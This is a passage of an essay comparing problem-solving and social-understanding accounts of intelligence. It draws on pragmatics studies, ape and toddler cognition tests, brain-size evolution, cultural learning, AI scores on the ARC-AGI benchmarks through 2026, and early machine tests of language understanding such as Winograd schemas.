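If understanding people were just one use of problem solving, the people who are best at puzzles should also be best at understanding people. To some extent they are. People who reason well about logic and people with good theory of mind both do better in games like the one about Alice's friend with glasses. In 2014 Crystal Baker and colleagues combined studies in which more than 3,500 people took an intelligence test and named the feelings of people in photographs showing only the eyes. The correlation between the two scores was 0.24, so they shared about 6% of their variation. This suggests a real but fairly weak connection, although reading a face is a different task from interpreting a remark.

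Two abilities can be strongly correlated without being the same. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, because exercise and good health strengthen both, but somebody who breaks a leg can still lift a suitcase. Similarly, good schooling or a healthy brain could improve both reasoning and conversation even if they are separate abilities.

A weak correlation doesn't prove that abilities are different, either, because imperfect tests hide part of any connection. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of two tests, from 0 to 1, then

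$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 \times R_2}$$

If two tests measure exactly the same ability but each has a reliability of only 0.5, their scores will correlate at 0.5, even though the true correlation is 1. Tests of everyday understanding are especially prone to low reliability because nearly everyone gets most of the questions right and the few mistakes may be accidents.

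In *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use*, Floyd, Jouravlev and colleagues (2025) examined whether pragmatics is a single ability. They gave 776 people an eight-hour battery of tasks, which Nautilus reports covered irony, indirect requests, polite deceptions, metaphor and humour. The researchers looked for groups of tasks on which the same people did well. According to an earlier version of the study, *A tripartite structure of pragmatic language abilities*, they found three such groups among the first 376 participants after allowing for IQ. They found the same groups in 400 new people.

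One group of tasks depends on knowing social conventions, another on hearing differences in tone, and the third, as MIT News describes it, on knowing how the physical world works. Allowing for IQ removes whatever IQ and the tasks have in common, so it doesn't show that IQ is irrelevant to pragmatics. But if pragmatics were only the reasoning that IQ tests measure, little except chance variation should have been left, and chance wouldn't produce the same three groups twice.

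The result also makes it harder to treat understanding speakers as a single ability. If one module handled comprehension, the tasks would more naturally form a single group, though Sperber and Wilson could reply that one module draws on several kinds of knowledge. Anyone who says that pragmatics is the core of general intelligence has to say which part of pragmatics they mean. Reasoning about causes is the most plausible candidate, but it belongs at least as much to the puzzle tradition.

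### How the abilities develop

Studies of adults with brain damage can show what people can do with impaired language, but not whether they needed language to learn to do it. All four men in Willems and colleagues' game had used language fluently for most of their lives. PH could reason about beliefs without much grammar, although children with better grammar do better on such tests. Apperly and colleagues suggest that this may be because children need grammar to acquire an ability that adults can then use without it.

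Fedorenko and colleagues doubt that language has even this role. They cite evidence that in young children the language network is already separate from the brain areas for reasoning. They also cite evidence that some deaf children who grow up with little or no language still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though some of their reasoning develops late.

Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was deaf from birth and had no access to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She never learned much language. She did well on several tests of perceiving shapes and positions, but poorly on Raven's matrices and on putting pictures in order. This might mean that reasoning needs words, or she might have struggled because she had missed three decades of explanations, stories and schooling. In that case, language mattered to her reasoning because other people could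 have used it to teach her.

Autism provides more direct evidence about development, because the differences are present from early childhood. A child who finds conversation hard can evidently grow up to be very good at unfamiliar puzzles. But such children also grow up among people who name things for them and teach them to count, so this doesn't show that they could have developed the ability alone.

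## What set human intelligence apart from that of other apes

Other apes share most of our ancestry but have no science, law or farming, so comparing people with them may show which ability made the difference. Our ancestors may have become more intelligent than other apes by getting better at solving problems or at understanding one another. Either answer would be about how general intelligence arose, which doesn't necessarily tell us what it is now.

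### Crusoe and Friday

In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) wrote that apes reason impressively in laboratories, but that he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of reasoning on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months did little except eat, sleep and play. He doubted that animals would evolve abilities far beyond their needs, so he wondered what apes needed so much intelligence for.

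Tool use may not explain what set human intelligence apart from that of other apes. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, and a researcher called Teleki, who tried this himself, couldn't work out in advance which probe to use, where to put it or how to twiddle it. He had to learn by trial and error or, better, by copying an experienced chimpanzee named Leakey. Humphrey concluded that such skills require knowledge more than reasoning, and that an animal able to learn them from others has less need to be inventive.

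Humphrey thought that an ape's hard problems came from dealing with other apes. Robinson Crusoe had to find food and shelter on his island, but in Humphrey's view his life became really difficult when Man Friday arrived. An ape that wants something from a companion has to consider several ways the companion might respond, plan for each, and change the plan when the companion does something else. Humphrey compared this to a chess player's decision tree. He also thought this need to outthink companions would start an arms race, because the cleverest apes would have the most offspring and each generation would face cleverer rivals.

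This is the social intelligence hypothesis, and it supports the rival view less than it seems to. Looking ahead through a tree of possible moves is search in Newell and Simon's sense. Humphrey's "high-level" intelligence is the ability to infer what will follow from a new combination of events, which is close to solving novel problems. If he is right, the puzzle tradition's description of what evolved may be correct, even though the ability evolved for social life.

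Outwitting a rival also differs from understanding what a speaker means, because an ape can predict that a rival will grab a fruit without the rival trying to tell it anything. Goody (1998), in *Social Intelligence and the Emergence of Roles and Rules*, complained that the main collections of research on the hypothesis hardly mentioned spoken language, apart from her own contribution. She wanted to extend the hypothesis to conversation, in which people have to agree on a meaning. Levinson's claim that an ability to interact made language possible is one such extension.

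### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and a care centre in Indonesia. Some tasks were about objects and others about people. The researchers reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should outperform the apes by about the same amount on both kinds of task.

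| Average score | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a person's cue to find food | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Gesturing to get hidden food | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |

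The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as support for the "cultural intelligence" hypothesis, that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire their other cognitive skills.

Much of the children's lead over the chimpanzees comes from learning by demonstration, which makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children average about 69% and the chimpanzees about 49%, so the gap shrinks from 38 points to 20, which is still large.

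The equal overall scores on physical tasks also hide differences. The children did better on three of the four tasks about causes, such as using noise to work out which container held a reward, while the chimpanzees were better at using the stick. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that the human speciality might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would fit the definition of intelligence as solving novel problems. They added that this understanding may have evolved for dealing with minds and later spread to objects, but their set of tasks can't test that.

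The comparison also can't show that children and chimpanzees have the same potential for physical reasoning. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. The children's later lead might come from culture, as the researchers think, or from a general ability that matures slowly. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* also reports that monkeys do about as well as apes on these tasks, although their brains are much smaller. If the tasks barely separate monkeys from apes, they may also miss differences between apes and people.

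The social scores raise a different problem, because only the children were tested by a member of their own species. Herrmann and colleagues replied that earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no sign that this mattered. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects, and boldness did not predict social scores. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the apes were frightened, but even a relaxed chimpanzee may find a human face hard to read or see no reason to copy a human.

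### The helpful finger

Michael Tomasello, who worked on the battery, thinks that a failure to understand pointing shows what apes lack. *Why don't apes point?* (Tomasello, 2006) describes a study in which a "helper" first tilted the right container to show an ape the food inside. Then the helper pointed to the container instead, looking back and forth between it and the ape. The apes paid attention and wanted the food, but they chose no better than chance. Human infants begin to understand such cues between about nine and fifteen months.

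To understand someone pointing at a bucket, an ape has to follow the finger and also work out why the person wants it to look there. Tomasello (2007) says that someone who points is in effect telling the other person, "If you look over there, you'll know what I mean." He attributes the human ability to understand this to shared intentionality, a set of skills and motives for forming joint goals, attending to things together and helping others by informing them. On this account, an ape could be good at working out what a competitor wants and still not understand an offer of help.

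Some experiments fit this well. Chimpanzees that ignored a helpful gesture could find the food when a person reached for it as if to take it. MacLean and Hare (2015) recount a 2006 study by Herrmann and Tomasello in which apes were better at understanding a gesture that forbade them to search a place than a similar gesture meant to help. But in MacLean and Hare's own study, chimpanzees and bonobos used helpful gestures and not prohibitive ones. The apes' difficulty may therefore depend more on details of the task than on whether they expect help.

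Upbringing matters as well. *Understanding the Point of Chimpanzee Pointing* notes that captive chimpanzees start pointing without training, while wild ones hardly ever point, although both have the same genes. Even captive apes point differently from human infants. Van der Goot, Tomasello and Liszkowski (2014), in *Differences in the Nonverbal Requests of Great Apes and Human Infants*, found that all 12 apes they tested approached an object before asking for it, whereas the 44 infants often pointed from a distance.

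If apes struggle with human pointing because humans are a different species, they should understand other apes' pointing better. *When apes point the finger* describes a test in which an ape that had seen where food was pointed it out to a human while a second ape watched. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans all failed to use the other ape's gesture. This weakens the objection about human testers but doesn't rule it out, because the gesture was meant for the human rather than the watching ape.

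Dogs are a bigger problem for the view that understanding helpful gestures made humans generally intelligent. Dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks with people but worse on physical tasks. Tomasello could reply that dogs treat pointing as an order and don't try to work out what the person means. Even so, following human gestures well has not made dogs versatile.

### Reasoning for an audience

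In a 2011 article and a 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that even reasoning has a social origin. They note that listeners need protection from speakers like Carol, who was bored and so said it was late. A listener who doesn't trust a speaker can ask for reasons, and a speaker who wants to be believed can offer some. Mercier and Sperber argue that the ability to find and judge reasons evolved for these exchanges, not to help people think alone.

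This would explain why people mostly look for reasons to support what they already believe. The habit hinders someone trying to discover the truth alone, but helps someone trying to win an argument, provided the listeners are critical. In a 2016 experiment by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, people gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and later judged some of those arguments, which were presented as another participant's. Of the people who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument.

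Arguing can also lead people to the truth. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students Wason's card task in 1998, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Somebody in each successful group still had to think of the right cards, so discussion may help mainly by letting that person convince the others.

Mercier and Sperber's theory also covers reasoning only in the narrow sense of dealing with reasons that one could put into words. They accept that people and animals draw many other inferences without using such reasons. The theory therefore doesn't cover a chimpanzee's use of a stick to reach a reward, which involves no attempt to persuade anyone.

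### Fruit, leaves and large brains

The social intelligence hypothesis predicts that primates with more complicated social lives should have larger brains, and early studies found that species living in larger groups did have larger brains. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) tested this on about 140 species, several times as many as most earlier studies. After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, it found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and that neither group size nor mating system made a difference. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien suggests that getting and eating fruit takes more thought because fruit grows in scattered places, ripens at different times and often has a tough skin.

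However, a link between eating fruit and having a larger brain may have little to do with thinking. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) concluded from a study of 128 primate species that switching to a diet of leaves had made brains smaller, perhaps because a gut that can digest leaves uses energy that would otherwise go to the brain. They also found that brains grew relatively larger when species moved to more complex social systems, though larger groups were associated with slightly smaller brains.

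The answer also depends on what one measures. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, compared 44 published analyses. Social life tended to correlate with the absolute size of the brain and of the neocortex (its outer layer), while diet correlated with brain size relative to the body. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, warn that such correlations don't show causation. Large brains might have evolved for another reason and then allowed animals to live in larger groups.

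### Me against nature

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to identify causes with a mathematical model. Each simulated female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain uses more energy but holds more skills for obtaining it. She may have to obtain energy alone ("me versus nature"), with a partner ("us versus nature"), against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. The researchers varied the mix of these challenges to see which produced human-sized brains and bodies.

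The scenario that best matched humans had 60% lone challenges, 30% cooperation, 10% competition between groups and no competition between individuals. These percentages are shares of the challenges, not of their effects on brain growth. In this scenario, more cooperation makes brains *smaller*, because an individual who can rely on a partner's skills saves energy by growing less brain. Humphrey's arms race can occur in the model, but it doesn't last. As rivals become cleverer, getting energy from them becomes so difficult that a large brain no longer brings in enough energy to support itself. Challenges from nature, such as cracking nuts, don't become harder in this way.

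The result is good evidence against the idea that outwitting others was enough to produce the human brain, but it is much weaker evidence about the role of understanding others. Partners in the model combine their skills without teaching each other. Human-sized brains evolved only if young individuals kept benefiting substantially from each new skill as they learned more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have made this possible, because a child surrounded by skilled adults has useful things to learn for longer. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, calls ecology the "clear winner" but notes that the model omits cultural dynamics, so any role for culture is speculative.

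A later version of the model makes it even harder to say what large brains were for. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), natural selection acts directly on fertility, and the brain grows as a by-product because the two develop together. This happens only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment and, apparently, a culture that accumulates knowledge.

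Some animals evolved intelligence with little social life. Many octopuses, squid and cuttlefish live mostly alone and die after breeding once, so they have little chance to teach their young. Yet they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates for their body size. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species and found larger brains in those that live in shallow water or on the seafloor, where there is more food and more to learn about getting it. They found no link between brain size and measures of social life.

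Tool use also shows that construction doesn't require anything like human communication. In 2002 Alex Weir and colleagues reported that Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, had bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Betty may have been applying a familiar method to a new material rather than solving a novel problem, since Christian Rutz and colleagues found in 2016 that wild-caught crows of the same species often bend the twigs they use as tools. Crows and octopuses show that animals can be good problem solvers without understanding speakers. Neither is nearly as versatile as humans, though, so understanding speakers could still be what set human intelligence apart.

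### Methods that nobody could invent alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to knowledge built up over generations. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in 1861 beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but probably didn't prepare it safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

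This argument can connect the two views. People who understand their teachers can learn methods that no individual could have invented, and use them to solve problems they couldn't otherwise solve. Humphrey had already called ape society a "polytechnic school" for practical skills, though he thought the lessons themselves required little intelligence.

Small differences in how well learners understand can have large effects. Suppose a method has 10 steps and passes through 10 generations, so that learners have to get 100 steps right, and nobody rediscovers a step once it is lost. The chance that the whole method survives is

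$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.90^{100} \approx 0.00003$$

depending on whether learners get each step right 99% or 90% of the time. A learner who can tell which of a teacher's movements are part of the lesson, and can ask when she isn't sure, will make fewer mistakes than one who only watches.

A formal model that Basava and colleagues describe supports the general point. Its simulated animals can learn by themselves or from others, and under most conditions they evolve to learn mainly by themselves. They evolve to rely on others only if knowledge passes between them accurately enough compared with what they could work out alone. Under a narrow range of conditions, this leads to a runaway process in which more knowledge favours larger brains and larger brains hold more knowledge. The runaway process also requires that learners have access to several others who know different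 things. These requirements could explain why the combination of large brains and learning from others is so rare, even though it seems so useful.

The model doesn't include a mechanism for accurate transmission. Mind-reading could make transmission accurate, but so could patience with the young or careful imitation. Teleki learned to fish for termites from a chimpanzee that presumably wasn't trying to teach him. The case for understanding speakers is stronger for knowledge that people can't get by watching, such as which plants will be poisonous next month or why a seemingly pointless step matters.

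Those who define intelligence as solving novel problems can reply that someone had to discover each step before anyone could teach it. The discoveries may have been small, and some were surely accidents, but a group whose members understood one another and discovered nothing would have nothing new to pass on. Cultural learning explains why a person has so many methods available, but not how she chooses among them or what she does when none of them works.

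## How AI systems do on novel problems

Language models have learned more methods than any person could, because their developers train them on a large share of what people have written. A model that solves a problem may therefore just be applying a method that a person discovered. To find out whether it can solve problems without a method it has already learned, researchers need problems that are new to it, and Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to provide them.

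### Coloured grids

ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of the coloured-grid puzzles that the LARC study used. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old ones doesn't help. The ARC Prize Foundation says the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-coded operations. Language models did poorly for years, even as they improved on most other tests. That changed in late 2024 with o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

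ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. People take about 300 seconds on average for each puzzle, compared with 30 for the older ones. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* calculates from the foundation's figures that the average participant solved at most 53%, and reports that GPT-5.2 and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro had already done better. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90% on both tests, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

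The foundation doubts that the puzzles were still novel by then. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successes, millions of times. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, it gave the model numbers instead of colours and didn't mention ARC-AGI. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC-AGI's own colour code, so it had evidently been trained on such puzzles, though the individual rules may have been new to it.

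### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games whose rules and goals players have to discover for themselves. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. To make sure the games were different enough, the designers compared programs that could play them. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and deliberately made them unlike the 25 that anyone can play.

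The score depends on how many actions a system needs. If people finish a level in $h$ actions and the system finishes it in $a$, it scores

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If people finish a level in 10 actions, a system that takes 100 actions scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%, and one that takes 20 actions scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15, so a system that finishes only the first three can't score more than $(1+2+3)/15$, or 40%. To save money, the foundation also stops a system in official runs once it has used five times as many actions as people need, so the system that needs 100 actions would score nothing for the level.

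Only actions in the game count toward the score, and a system can reason for any length of time between them. The score therefore reflects how much experience a system needs, which matters in Chollet's definition of intelligence. It does not reflect how many possibilities the system considers before it moves, which mattered to Newell and Simon.

Descriptions of the human baseline differ because the foundation changed it. At launch, $h$ came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median player on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a lucky early choice could otherwise let one player set a standard that others could not reach. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so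 that one poor level would have less effect on the overall score. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The median covers only people who finished the level. The blogger momom2 objects that the foundation defines the human score as 100% without analysing how many people solve each game or what they score on average. The objection is a good one, because people finished only 145 of their 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished the hardest, and the private games are harder still. A system that scores 100% therefore does much better than an ordinary member of the public.

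### From below 1% to 99.9%

When the test came out, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's study of 160 runs by two slightly later models. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth action that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game Breakout and made no progress. Like the man who imagined a system of ropes on the river, it was working on a problem it had made up.

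Scores then rose very fast. In July, Alberto noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, while a model three months older had scored 0.43%, and that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mastered it in September. The table includes figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the results the foundation announced on 4 December.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
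|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software around a model that passes it the task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The foundation's standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only what the model wrote down. The other harness, which the foundation calls a Provider Adapter, preserves the reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long.

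ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than its best score with the standard harness. On games it solved with both harnesses, Astra processed about half as much text with the adapter, presumably because it didn't have to work things out again. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, warns that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, mixes the two harnesses. The fair comparisons are Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, both on the standard harness, or Astra's 99.9% with the 38.3% that OpenAI obtained for Sol in its own test.

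ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win using only its own notes, and it uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms. But the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players could remember the game from one move to the next.

Some harnesses distort the result. Researchers at Duke University built one while working on three of the public games. With it, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the 97.1% was probably the researchers' own. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet likewise rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test, but accepts general settings available to every customer.

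With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but it found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game works.

Astra's best run cost \$18,817 for 55 games, or about \$342 a game, while the foundation paid its human players roughly \$13 for each game they tried. Prices depend on many things besides effort, so these figures don't show how much searching Astra did, which is what Newell and Simon would want to know.

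### How Astra plays

Astra's notes are valuable evidence of how it succeeds, which scores don't show. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a shorthand for each game. In one game, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded what to do to two coloured mechanisms, and in what order. Other notes listed which square controlled what, where the player was and which way it was facing.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program that found routes, then added one for fighting and another that predicted where the patrols would go. It wrote a fourth to compare the predictions with what happened. The human players couldn't use programs like these, so this test can't show whether Astra or people are better at the games.

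Astra did the kind of construction that researchers in the puzzle tradition admire. Newell and Simon didn't know how a program could find a new description that makes a problem easier. Astra replaced a picture of several thousand squares with a few lines of symbols, then planned with the symbols. The models that failed in the spring had often identified similar facts about a game but hadn't combined them into anything usable.

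### A problem nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics avoid most of the doubts about training data, because nobody can train a model on a proof that doesn't exist yet. Faisal mentions two such results from 2026: a proof by OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid flows when an outside force acts on it, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude.

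Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number $s$ greater than 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have the form $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that $a$ is exactly 1/2 at every other zero. This matters because the positions of these other zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. Computers had checked trillions of them without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many zeros, so checking them one by one could not prove the hypothesis.

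Mathematicians had failed to find a proof for more than 160 years, so the problem was novel for everyone. Solving it is a clear success by the puzzle tradition's definition, although a proof that a person and a model produced together doesn't show what the model could have done alone. The organisers of the ARC Prize think both proofs draw on the same abilities they list for the ARC-AGI-3 games: acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration.

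Critics of that tradition can point out that people had already framed the problem. The question and the test of a correct answer were both exact. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team made a similar point, saying that AI in 2026 could work exhaustively through open problems once somebody had formalised them. Winograd and Flores thought that the essence of intelligence lay in what happens before a problem is formalised. However, a human mathematician who settled the question would have started from the same statement, and nobody would think less of her for it. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra also had to work out the goal for itself, although it could assume that there was one.

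### Systems built for the test

A program can pass an intelligence test without being able to do much else. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi, a student, and the computer scientist David Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that got roughly average scores on several IQ tests. It worked by recognising the usual kinds of question. Such a score is a useful sign of intelligence in people because a person who gets it can also cook a meal and follow a conversation, but the program could do neither.

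Small systems have also done surprisingly well on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize gave an award for a neural network with about 7 million weights, tiny by current standards, that scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on only about a thousand puzzles. According to Faisal, a network with 76 million weights has since scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

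In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used a program that searches for short programs to reproduce the examples in each puzzle, without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. A version of it also rediscovered equations in physics and biology from noisy measurements, so the method isn't entirely narrow.

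Systems built for the foundation's 2026 contest did far better. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24% the year before. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access. On ARC-AGI-3, the best entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and Chen's was 1.4 points behind.

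Vakde's network starts with almost no knowledge and sees very few puzzles, so by Chollet's formula it may be more efficient on these puzzles alone than Astra, which had learned from a vast amount of text. But the formula averages over a range of tasks, and a network that can only do coloured grids scores zero on the others. A high score on one test is therefore good evidence of general intelligence only if nobody prepared the system for that test.

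The private games make memorising useless, but OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games, as the foundation believes happened with the earlier puzzles. It is therefore hard to be sure that the games tested Astra on novel problems. The best reply is that models of this type also prove theorems and write software. Their performance on such different tasks is more convincing evidence of general intelligence than any score on ARC-AGI-3, because a developer who prepares a model for everything people can think of testing has come close to making it general.

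### Claims that AGI has arrived

In spring 2026, leading models still scored below 1% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet as saying that any rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards AGI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the physicist who coined the term had recently said that AGI was already here, but they can't have based that on these games. According to Constantin, OpenAI did base its declaration of the "AGI era" in September on them, because Astra had scored 99.9%.

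ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. It had said at launch that mastering the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize points out that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

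OpenAI's charter sets a different standard, which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A score on unfamiliar games doesn't show whether Astra meets it. According to an EconoTimes article on Astra's two scores (2026), OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of such work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and none of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees.

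Someone who thinks AGI has arrived may complain that the foundation changes the test whenever a machine passes it. The foundation can answer that its definition has stayed the same and only the tests change, because the problems in a test become less novel as developers learn what is in it. This is a good defence as long as each new test demands only what ordinary people can do. But Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will require new ideas, and many people who finished the games in San Francisco might fail a test of that.

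## How AI systems do at understanding what people mean

Many people who would fail a test of new ideas can still hold a conversation, and the best-known test of whether a machine can think uses only conversation. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described an "imitation game" in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the questioner. Turing then imagined a computer taking the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

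Turing asked whether machines can think, and his paper hardly uses the word "intelligence", as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. But one of the conversations Turing imagined depends on understanding what a speaker means. A questioner asks someone who has written a sonnet whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The poet objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and the questioner replies that Christmas is one. The poet doubts that the questioner is serious, because by "a winter's day" people mean a typical one.

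### Early tests, up to 2024

Tricks could help a machine in Turing's game. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human by posing as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its odd English and its ignorance. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed an alternative in 2011, named after Winograd. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence ending in "small". The reader has to say what "it" refers to. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, just as it didn't determine who had no money in Winograd's sentence about Sam and Bill.

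In a 2016 contest the best program got 58% right, little better than guessing. By 2019 language models were scoring around 90%, close to human performance. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped Levesque develop the challenge, concluded that programs had defeated it without acquiring the common sense it was meant to detect. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had found one reason, which was that word associations gave away some of the answers. They built a much larger set of such problems and removed the ones with this flaw. The best model then scored 79%, against 94% for people.

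In 2022 Laura Ruis and colleagues tested whether language models understand implicature. For example, someone who is asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" answers "I wore gloves", and the model has to say whether this means yes or no. People got about 86% right, while most of the models did little better than guessing. Models trained to follow instructions did better, and GPT-4, which the researchers added in 2023, matched people when it first reasoned step by step.

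Results on theory of mind were similarly mixed. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to a test could make a model fail. In one of his stories, a transparent bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 said that a person looking at the bag would believe the label, even though the popcorn was visible. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4 and two other models a set of tests that 1,907 people also took. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and irony, but worse on faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and Lisa tells her they are horrible. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't give enough information. When they asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, it answered correctly, so it could draw the inference but tended not to commit to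 it when asked directly.

### Five minutes with a stranger

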